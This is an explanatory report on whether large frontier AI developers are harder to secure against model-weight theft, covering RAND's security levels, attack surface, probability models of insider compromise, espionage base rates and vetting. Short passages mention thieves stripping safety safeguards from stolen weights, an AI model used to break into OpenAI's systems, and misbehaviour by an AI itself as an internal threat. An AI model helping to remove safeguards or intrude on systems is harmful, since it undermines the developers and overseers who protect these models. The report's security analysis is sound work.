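# Are large AI developers harder to secure than small ones?

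## What is the claim that size makes an AI developer harder to secure?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The claim is that a large one is harder to secure because it employs more people, depends on more software and runs its models in more places, and a thief can try all of them. A developer's most valuable possession is its models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Protecting them from capable thieves is expensive, and a common opposing argument in AI policy is that only large developers can afford it, so strict security keeps small ones out.

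### What a thief gets

Most of the money goes into making a model, and running it is cheap by comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These models and prices are old, but the gap between development and running costs makes theft attractive.

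A rival who wants to reproduce the weights honestly needs the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. A thief can skip training but still needs computers to run the copy and knowledge of the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might infer it from the weights.

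The owner also has no control over a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards against misuse are built into the weights. A thief could therefore remove these safeguards and pass on an unrestricted model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited press coverage of Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. These statements are compatible if a leak is different from a theft. Neither is very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

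There is better evidence that rivals want what the weights contain. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were using distillation against US frontier models. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so it needs no copy of the weights.

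### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to sort possible attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each one.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and better ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority targets |
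| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

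Each level includes every measure from the levels below it, and cost and effort rise steeply with the level. SL1 mostly requires using ordinary commercial products properly. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, the weights, except those in production use, are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach it (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to set out specific requirements.

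The biggest developers are some way short of that. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic had conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using novel attacks. Both sides of the argument about size can use this evidence. If firms this rich are stuck at the middle of the scale, either security is so expensive that a small firm has no hope of affording it, or wealth and size help less than one would think.

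### The argument that security keeps small developers out

The argument about security combines two ideas, economies of scale and barriers to entry. An organisation has economies of scale when its cost per unit of output falls as it grows, usually because it can spread fixed costs, which it must pay whatever its size, over more output. A barrier to entry is a cost or requirement that burdens newcomers more than firms already in the market.

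RAND's security benchmarks are the same for a developer with sixty employees and one very good model as for a firm with a hundred times its revenue. SL2 requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. SL3 requires a programme for detecting insider threats, and an elite outside team with substantial funding to attack the developer's defences. SL4 adds a security team that can find unknown software flaws itself and has experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. The larger firm may need more of some of these, but it would hardly need a hundred times as much of each.

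Besides having more money, large firms can attract the scarce people who know how to do this work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing another Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that a former head of the NSA sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. The sixty-person firm would probably struggle to match that.

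If a government required SL3 or SL4 of everyone who trains a frontier model, the incumbents would pay reluctantly, and some newcomers would never start. The argument holds if the fixed security costs are large compared with what a newcomer can raise, even if other security costs vary.

### The argument that size works against security

The reply begins with the attack surface, which is all the points (people, software, machines, sites, partners) through which an attacker could get in or take data out. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories that range from password theft to bribery to armed break-in, and warned that extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker may need only one neglected entry point. If a developer adds entry points as it grows, much of its security cost grows with it. In its strongest form, the reply consists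 of four claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

A developer with more people has more insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access, including employees, contractors, suppliers' technicians and partners. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. For models that developers use internally, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders as one of two main threats, alongside misbehaviour by the AI itself. Hiring more people also gives spies more chances to join as staff. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had applied to it for jobs and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors might put pressure on staff after they joined.

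As a developer grows, it also accumulates internal tools, outside vendors and connections between systems that nobody planned as a whole. At SL3, RAND wants the developer to monitor and secure its entire supply chain, down to the air conditioners, and that chain is longer for a company with many offices and products. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes what appears to be the same break-in as part of a bug-hunting programme. Getting into a company's systems falls well short of stealing its model weights, but the episode shows that a handful of outsiders can find a gap in the software of one of the best-funded developers in the world.

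The claim about deployments is that a developer with many customers must run its models in many places, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. They need only one badly guarded copy to steal the weights, however well the others are protected. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. A small laboratory that sells nothing might have only the first three. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than a publicly deployed one, and possibly harder. But a developer of any size can make extra copies. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

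The claim about state attention is about how many attackers a developer faces, while the other three are about how many ways in there are. RAND reports that even the most capable states rarely mount top-priority operations. They therefore have to choose their targets, and a famous developer is an obvious choice. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, singled out one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as signs of a dangerous advance in hacking ability. His remarks are evidence that he has noticed the two companies, but not of an operation against them, and they don't show whether he noticed the companies because of their size or because of their models' ability.

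### What exactly rises with size?

People who say that large developers are "harder to secure" can mean at least three things, and they often slide between them.

The claim that large AI developers are harder to secure may mean that the total cost of security rises with size. It almost certainly does, but large firms also spend more on things like electricity, so a higher total doesn't show that they are harder to secure.

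They may mean that the cost of security per unit of output rises as a developer grows. Let S(q) be the yearly cost of holding a given security level, say SL3, at output q. There are economies of scale where S(q)/q falls as q grows, and diseconomies of scale where it rises. Suppose a developer's output grows tenfold. If its security bill grows fourfold, the cost per unit falls by 60 percent, which is an economy of scale even though the total is higher. If the bill grows fifteenfold, the cost per unit rises by 50 percent, which is a diseconomy of scale.

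Or they may mean that a larger developer is more likely to have its weights stolen than a smaller one that spends the same amount on security and takes the same measures. All four claims support this reading most directly. But a larger developer can spend more, bring the risk back down and still pay less per unit of output than a small competitor. RAND's levels are defined by which attackers a system can stop, not by how much its owner has spent, so a developer with a larger attack surface has to spend more to reach the same level. The four claims alone don't show whether that cost grows faster than output.

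Economies of scale mean that the cost per unit falls as a developer grows, so only a rising cost per unit directly contradicts them. A larger developer can have economies of scale and still face a higher total cost, or a higher risk at equal effort.

Whether a diseconomy appears can depend on how output is measured. "Output" could mean revenue, the amount of text a model produces for customers, or the number of frontier models trained. A firm that serves ten times as many customers with the same model has grown tenfold on one measure and not at all on another. Cost per unit may also fall at first and rise later. The largest developers would then face a real diseconomy, but a newcomer would still face the high unit costs of starting small, so the barrier to entry would remain.

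The claim about insiders should distinguish the workforce from the access pool, which is the set of people who could copy the weights or help someone else do so. The pool is usually far smaller than the workforce, because most work with a model can be done through software that returns its answers without exposing the weights. Constantin reports that staff from elsewhere in Meta cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The pool also includes people the developer does not employ, such as a cloud provider's technician with the right keys.

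Know-how is harder to confine than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that the ideas behind a model are scattered across code, documents, messages and human expertise, and that some of them can escape in a brief conversation. A developer that doubles its research staff has probably increased the number of people who could give away its methods, but not necessarily the number who could steal the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how few people should have access to the weights, and some wanted the number in the low tens. If a developer grew from 500 employees to 5,000 but still gave only 40 people access, the most familiar version of the insider claim, which counts employees, would badly overstate the added risk of weight theft.

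## How does the chance of a compromised insider grow with the number of people who have access?

A compromised insider is someone with access who acts for an outside party or steals for personal reasons. The more people who can access a model's weights, the more likely it is that at least one of them is compromised. Basic probability is enough to calculate how quickly that chance rises, but it is much harder to find out how likely any one person is to become compromised.

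### The basic formula

Suppose that n people have access to the weights (n is the access pool, not the whole workforce). Suppose also that each has the same probability p of becoming compromised in a given year, whatever the others do. Each person stays honest with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n stay honest with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does not is

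1 − (1 − p)^n.

When np is small, the chance of at least one compromised insider is close to np, so doubling the number of people with access roughly doubles the risk. Here is that chance for two illustrative values of p.

| People with access | Yearly risk if p = 0.1% | Yearly risk if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |

With p at 0.1%, going from 20 people to 200 multiplies the chance of a compromised insider by nine, but going from 200 to 2,000 multiplies it by less than five, because no probability can exceed 100%. The risk per person with access therefore never rises as the pool grows, so this formula alone does not show a diseconomy of scale.

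If a developer has to keep the total risk below some limit r, each of the n people with access can have a risk p of only about r/n. With a limit of 2% a year, p can be 0.1% in a pool of 20, but only 0.01% in a pool of 200 and 0.001% in a pool of 2,000. Giving each new person the same checks as everyone else keeps p the same, so the total risk rises as the pool grows. If each further reduction in p is more expensive than the last, a larger pool also costs more per person to secure, which could produce a real diseconomy of scale.

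Doubling the years of access raises the chance as much as doubling the number of people. If p is 0.1%, twenty people with access for ten years pose the same 18% risk as 200 people with access for one year. A developer whose pool doubles annually from 20 to 320 people has accumulated 620 person-years of access by the end of its fifth year, and a 46% chance of at least one compromised insider. If the pool had stayed at 20, the chance would be just under 10%.

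### Unequal people and selective recruiters

Some people are more likely to turn than others. The chance that everyone stays honest is the product of their individual chances of staying honest, and when the risks are small, the chance that at least one person turns is roughly the sum of the individual risks. Suppose that in a pool of 200, 190 people have a 0.01% chance each of turning and the other ten have a 1.81% chance each. The average is still 0.1% and the chance that at least one turns is still about 18%, but about nine tenths of that risk comes from the ten people. Removing their access would cut it to about 2%, while removing any one other person's access would change almost nothing.

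Headcount is a poor guide to insider risk when new hires differ from the people already there. If a developer starts with twenty old colleagues who have good reason to trust each other and then hires strangers, its risk may grow faster than its headcount.

Nobody has a good way of identifying the risky ten. The US National Academies found that if major security risks make up one in 1,000 or fewer of the people screened, at least hundreds of innocent people would fail a polygraph, or lie detector test, for each spy it catches, even under optimistic assumptions about its accuracy.

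An outside recruiter looks for vulnerable people rather than choosing at random. Suppose one person in a hundred has a serious weakness, such as a ruinous debt, and a recruiter can find such a person whenever the pool contains one. If the recruiter risks only one approach a year, and it works 30% of the time, the yearly chance of success is about 5% for a pool of 20, 26% for 200 and 30% for 2,000. A pool of 200 probably already has someone suitable, so the next 1,800 people add little unless the recruiter can risk several attempts. These invented numbers illustrate how a determined recruiter could make a medium-sized pool almost as dangerous as a huge one.

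The best public data on how espionage starts come from Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It covers 209 Americans known from public sources to have committed espionage or closely related offences, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. Of the 66 in this later group whose route into espionage is known, 39 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends recruited eight and relatives recruited three.

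So a foreign service made the approach in only about a quarter of recent cases. Richards Heuer, writing for a US government security research centre, reports a similar pattern over an earlier 20-year period, when about 75% of the Americans with clearances who were arrested for espionage had volunteered or had followed a close friend who had. He explains that foreign buyers struggle to find a willing seller because they have to search in secret. If AI developers are like this, the basic formula, in which people turn for their own reasons, fits most cases better than a model in which a recruiter searches through the staff. But a state that badly wanted one company's weights might search harder than the services in these studies did.

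### Insiders who fail, and insiders who know each other

A compromised person still has to get the weights out. If a share s of compromised people succeed, the p in the formula becomes p times s. In Herbig's recent group, the authorities stopped 28% before they had passed anything on. With s at 72%, the risk for a pool of 200 falls only from 18% to 13%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the study mostly covers people who were eventually caught. Some took a long time to catch, with about 18% of the recent group spying for five years or more.

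The assumption of independence is weaker, because spies sometimes recruit or work with one another. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who spied for Cuba, befriended Ana Montes at graduate school in 1984 and recruited her. Montes became the top official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, took secrets home to his wife Gwendolyn, who had no clearance and typed them up for their Cuban handlers. Herbig found 62 offenders since 1947 who had no clearance when they began, 21 of whom worked through an accomplice who had access.

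Colleagues may also become compromised for a common reason without speaking to each other. Layoffs, a scandal or a bitter dispute about what the company is doing could raise everyone's p at once. Suppose p is zero in nine years out of ten and 1% in the tenth, so that the average is still 0.1%. The yearly chance of at least one compromised insider, averaged over good years and bad, becomes 1.8% for 20 people, 9% for 200 and 10% for 2,000. These chances are lower than before because the cases bunch together in the bad years. Bunching makes a large pool look better for a developer that one thief could ruin, but worse for a developer that relies on its staff to check each other, because several of them may be compromised at once.

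### What a second approver adds

Under two-person control, copying the weights needs the approval of a second authorised person, so a lone thief should fail. The risk is now the chance that at least two people are compromised. To get it, one subtracts from the earlier expression the chance that exactly one person is:

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1).

When np is small, this probability is about n²p²/2, so doubling the number of people with access roughly quadruples the risk, whereas in the earlier case it only doubled it. The table shows the figures for an average p of 0.1%, both when cases are independent and when they are bunched, with one bad year in ten.

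| People with access | At least one, independent | At least two, independent | At least one, bunched | At least two, bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% | 1.8% | 0.17% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% | 9% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% | 10% | 10% |

If insiders are compromised independently of one another, two-person control cuts the risk about a hundredfold for a pool of 20 people and tenfold for 200, but by less than a third for 2,000. The reduction is largest for small pools, which already have the lowest risk. Two-person control is still important for a larger developer, because 200 people with it are about as safe as 20 without it.

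Much of this benefit is lost when compromises cluster. Whatever compromises one person is likely to compromise another, which makes the chance of two compromised people in the pool of 20 nine times as high. Long careers have a similar effect. If compromised people stay for three years on average, about three times as many are present at any moment, and the chance of having two at once in a small pool also rises about ninefold.

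All these figures count any two compromised people as a working pair, but often they would not be. They might serve different buyers without knowing about each other. Herbig counted 77 attempts by her recent group to pass information. Fifteen went to China, nine to Russia and seven to Cuba, and the rest were widely scattered, so two American spies picked at random would usually have had different buyers. One might also have left before the other turned, or the two might have access to different models.

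A developer can make it even harder for two compromised insiders to work together. If a computer picks the approver at random from a pool of 200, a thief with one accomplice has a 1 in 199 chance of getting that accomplice on any request, and repeated requests would look suspicious. Alternatively, the developer could require one approval from a separate security team. Suppose ten of the 200 people belong to that team, and a theft needs one compromised person inside it and another outside. If cases are independent and p is 0.1%, the chance that both exist is about 0.17% a year, a tenth of the chance when any two compromised people are enough. A developer with only a handful of staff may struggle to keep the two groups separate.

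The arithmetic can also overstate how much two-person control helps. Even a loyal approver won't stop a compromised colleague if they approve requests without checking them. If most approvals are like that, one compromised person is enough, and the risk goes back to 1 − (1 − p)^n.

### How often people with security clearances become spies

The values of p so far are assumptions. The closest we have to a measurement is the number of known American spies with security clearances divided by the number of people who hold a clearance.

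Of the 67 people in Herbig's recent group, 37 held a clearance when they began spying. Over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, that is about 1.4 new spies with clearances a year. In its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information, of whom 2,949,756 had access. The yearly rate is therefore about one in 3 million for everyone eligible and one in 2 million for those with access, so p is between 0.00003% and 0.00005%.

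That is more than 2,000 times lower than 0.1%. At such rates, even a group of 2,000 people with access would have at most a 0.1% chance of including a compromised insider in a year, so the size of the group would hardly matter.

There are good reasons to think the true rate is higher, but mismatched dates are a minor one. The cases start in 1990, while the official counts of clearances are recent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* notes that the 2012 count, of 4,917,751 people, was only the third ever made. Using that figure would change the rate for everyone eligible only slightly, to about one in 3.5 million.

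Undetected spies matter far more. Herbig writes that the government has undoubtedly not made some cases public and that nobody has uncovered others. Her data also leave out spies who were not US citizens. The calculation excludes 29 of her 67 recent offenders because they had no clearance, even when they helped someone who had one.

If p were 0.01%, 300 to 400 people with clearances would become spies every year, and if it were 0.1%, 3,000 to 4,000 would. US counterintelligence might miss dozens of new spies a year, and conceivably hundreds, but it is hard to believe that it misses thousands. So for ordinary cleared staff, 0.1% looks far too high, and 0.01% looks pessimistic but not absurd.

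An average over millions of people also combines those who have valuable secrets with those who don't. Of the 37 cleared spies, 26 held Top Secret clearances and 11 held Secret clearances, which are a lower level. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* counted 1,194,962 people with access at the Top Secret level and 1,636,979 at lower levels. That works out to about one spy a year per 1.2 million people at the Top Secret level and one per 3.9 million at lower levels. There are few cases, and the authorities may watch Top Secret staff more closely. But a threefold difference is what we would expect if more valuable secrets attract more buyers and tempt more sellers.

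Rates are lower still when measured across a wider population. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, compared the number of spies identified between 1990 and 2019 with the whole US population. The yearly chance of being an identified spy was about one in 13.1 million for people born in the US and one in 2.2 million for those born abroad. Neither figure is very useful as a value of p for AI staff, because almost no one in either population has secrets to sell. Firms were the victims in only 16.3% of the cases.

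An upper estimate of p counts everyone the government no longer trusts. Ten US intelligence agencies reported for 2017 that between 0% and 2.3% of their clearance reviews ended in a revocation. Most of these people were presumably not spies, and the agencies differed in how they counted, but a rate of one or two percent is still far higher than one in 2 million. How close p is to either number depends on how many unreliable people would actually steal something.

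### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a quite different source for p, models how long a large group could keep a secret if any member might reveal it. It uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as the yearly rate of leaks, where N is the number of people who know the secret. The chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − e^(−t × rate).

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had revealed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for the lowest p that fit.

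| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| The Tuskegee experiment, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

For a pool of 200 people, the lowest of these values gives a yearly risk of 0.08% and the highest gives nearly 5%. All three values are well above the rate for known spies, and the highest is about a quarter of the 0.1% used in the worked examples.

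Most of the gap between the cases comes from the headcounts. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff. Grimes knew that far fewer could have known about the programme, and deliberately used the larger number to get a cautious, low estimate of p. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would put p at about 0.04%, a hundred times higher. Using the 30,000 figure again counts the whole workforce instead of the people with access, and here that makes people look more trustworthy than they are.

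Hagen (2022) raises this objection and several others in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count those that never did, so p could be too high. Hagen also argues that the three cases have little in common, since researchers had openly published the Tuskegee study in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took enormous risks to reveal PRISM. In addition, a leak does not always expose a secret. Earlier insiders had disclosed parts of the NSA's spying to little effect because they lacked Snowden's proof.

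The objection about failed leaks is weaker for theft, because someone selling a model's weights doesn't have to convince a newspaper, only a buyer who can check that the copy works. A more serious problem is that Grimes estimated how often people reveal wrongdoing. Whistleblowers and thieves have different motives, so those estimates are weak evidence of how often someone would secretly sell a valuable file.

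Grimes also made a mathematical mistake, which he corrected five weeks later. His original equation was valid only if the number of people who knew the secret stayed constant. When he applied it to groups that shrink as members die, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk from each moment. This raised the number of people who could take part in a one-off plot before the chance of exposure within ten years passed 5% from around 650 to around 1,328. His main results assumed constant numbers, so the mistake did not affect them. The corrected approach is also the right one for a developer whose access pool keeps changing, which is why the calculation above adds up person-years.

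Even after the correction, Grimes treats a probability as if it were a rate. Because a probability cannot exceed one, his model gives at least about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, however many people share the secret. For a suppressed cancer cure known to 714,000 people, it gives 3.17 years, while a rate of Np would give about one. The difference hardly matters when Np is small, as it would have to be in any access pool worth defending.

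### Applying the numbers to AI developers

Estimates of p range from one in several million to about one in 4,000, and how much size matters depends heavily on where AI developers fall in that range. If their staff were compromised at the rate of known cases among Americans with clearances, even 2,000 people with access would be a minor worry. At Grimes's highest figure, 2,000 people would have a 39% chance of including a compromised insider within a year, compared with 0.5% for 20 people.

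AI developers probably belong nearer the top of the range than the bottom. Most people with a security clearance see only fragments of what a foreign state wants to know, but someone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the whole model. A state can therefore justify much more effort to recruit someone with access to the weights. The theft may also leave no trace, since the developer still has the original, so the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that p is low.

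High salaries probably lower the chance of a compromised insider less than one would think, because a rich researcher may still have a cause, a grudge or family abroad. Money was a motive for only 28% of Herbig's recent group, down from over 40% in earlier decades, and 68% of the group received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%.

A few of the people in the espionage data would pose no threat to an AI developer's weights. Ten of Herbig's 62 offenders without clearances relied on memory of secrets they had once seen, and nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. But people can remember a model's architecture, and RAND points out that many more people need to know it, including those who look for improvements and those who make the model run efficiently.

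Not knowing p matters less when comparing developers. As long as the risks are small and the people are alike, ten times as many people with access means about ten times the risk, whether p is 0.01% or a hundredth of that. Outsiders cannot work out the absolute risk without figures that developers do not publish. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access, and share their records of security violations and statistics on insider risk. The access counts would supply n, and the violation records would at least help to show which end of the range p is nearer to.

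## Can personnel vetting keep up with hiring at frontier developers?

Vetting means checking whether someone can be trusted with secrets, both before a developer hires them and while they work there. It is the most direct way to lower p, the chance that any one person with access becomes compromised. But it takes time, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring so quickly that many of their staff joined only recently.

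### How fast developers have grown

Headcount data is patchy because private companies rarely have to publish it. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives figures from 2023 for OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its figures from the filing for Anthropic's share sale. The recent OpenAI figures come from a Financial Times report of March 2026, which Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) summarises.

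| Developer | Date | Employees | Minimum share hired since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | |
| | Later in 2023 | 300 | 72% |
| | End of 2024 | About 940 | 68% |
| | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | 82% |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | |
| | Later in 2023 | 770 | 51% |
| | March 2026 | 4,500 | 83% |
| | End of 2026 (target) | 8,000 | 44% |
| Cohere | January 2023 | 150 | |
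| | Later in 2023 | 275 | 45% |

The last column assumes that nobody left between counts, so the true shares are higher. The gaps between counts range from about nine months to more than two years. If OpenAI meets its target, it will have added 3,500 people in about nine months, or nearly 400 a month. Anthropic added just over 200 a month, net of departures, between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

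Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence group are harder to compare with these firms because they belong to much larger companies. Counting only their own staff would leave out people elsewhere in the parent companies who can access valuable secrets.

### How many of the staff are new

Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees doubles to 2,000 in a year. If nobody leaves, half the workforce has less than a year's service. If 100 of the original staff leave, the developer has to replace them too, and the share rises to 55%. In general, if the workforce grows by a factor g and a fraction a of the original staff leave, the share with under a year's service is

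1 − (1 − a)/g.

A developer that grew by only 10%, with the same departures, would have 18%.

Anthropic has been growing faster than the developer in this example. The investor Paul Kedrosky, an outsider, estimates its median employee tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The headcounts are consistent with his estimate, but he also reasoned from the company's growth, so they don't confirm it independently. Growth from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, at a steady rate, means doubling about every eight and a half months. Half of the September workforce would therefore have joined within the previous eight and a half months, and about 63% within the previous year.

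New staff are harder to judge, since colleagues who have known someone for three months can't easily tell when that person starts behaving oddly. Software that flags unusual activity has a similar problem, because it needs a record of what is usual for that person. In a workforce that doubles every year, many interviewers are also new.

But a new employee has also had less time to be recruited, fall into debt or develop a grudge. The formula for insider risk depends on years of access, so someone who has had access for six months adds only half a year. Fast growth makes p harder to lower but doesn't necessarily raise it.

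### What an employer can and cannot check

An ordinary background check in the United States confirms a candidate's identity, education and past jobs, and searches criminal and sometimes credit records. It wouldn't normally show that the candidate's brother works for a foreign ministry, or that an old friend has started asking about the candidate's work.

Applicants for a US security clearance have to list foreign contacts, foreign travel and serious debts, and investigators interview people who know them and search records that no private employer can see. But only the government can grant a clearance, and it does so for people who need classified information in their work, which generally doesn't include a private company's model weights. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a contract with the Department of Defense, according to Engadget. The contract may allow some of its staff to obtain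 clearances, but most of them would have no reason to hold one.

Clearances don't reliably keep spies out either, since more than half of the recent spies Herbig studied had one when they began spying. The government could instead warn companies about particular people. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026), military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complained that the help was often one-sided.

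Private employers could do more themselves. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business article about the demand for insider-threat specialists, reports advice from the security chief at Verkada, a US security company. He recommends that firms with national security responsibilities look into candidates' finances and social connections, read their social media, give them polygraph tests if necessary, and recheck their finances periodically after they join.

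The polygraph tests would usually be illegal, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from asking applicants to take them. Such tests also wrongly flag many innocent people, so going without them may not matter much. The repeated financial checks look more useful because they could catch changes after hiring.

US law also restricts screening by national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to reject people because of their national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act applies a similar rule to employers with as few as four. There are exceptions, for example where a law or government contract limits who may do a job, and a company can decline to sponsor work visas. But a developer can't decide on its own to reject everyone born in China. If it could, it would lose many good researchers,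 nearly all of them innocent. The thresholds are low enough to cover a sixty-person laboratory as well as OpenAI, so small developers are no freer to screen this way.

The larger limitation is that checks at hiring can't catch people who are compromised later. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) that an approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. It can come years after the employer has finished its checks. Suppose half of all compromised insiders were compromised before they were hired and half afterwards. A perfect entry check would then halve p, but doubling the number of people with access would cancel the gain.

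### False applicants and a recorder at OpenAI

The warning to investors about false identities appears in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. People had already applied to the company under false identities, though companies also use such filings to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The passage Constantin quotes doesn't show how many such applicants there were, who sent them or whether any were hired.

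Vetting probably works best against applicants who fake their identity or career history. An employer can insist on meeting candidates in person, inspect their documents and call former managers on numbers it found itself. This work grows in proportion to the number of serious candidates, and a firm that hires 200 people a month can afford to check each of them. Someone who applies under their own name and has a real career is much harder to catch.

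The OpenAI case appears to be of this kind. On October 13, 2026, the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The device was an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who would probably meet Saudi ministers there.

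Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since 2025 and at Meta before that, according to a LinkedIn profile cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (Combs, 2026). His job at Meta would have counted in his favor in an ordinary background check, and such checks miss the kind of warning signs alleged in his case. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who, according to AsiaOne, had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

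A judge ordered the Saudi engineer held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November, prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and none of them involves model weights.

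If the allegations are true, the case fits the worry about fast hiring fairly well, since OpenAI had employed him for less than two years. It also shows that checks after hiring can work. OpenAI found the recorder, the charging document includes a still from surveillance video dated October 5, and the arrest was public eight days later. But the files suggest he may already have taken material by another route.

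### Linwei Ding and the limits of long service

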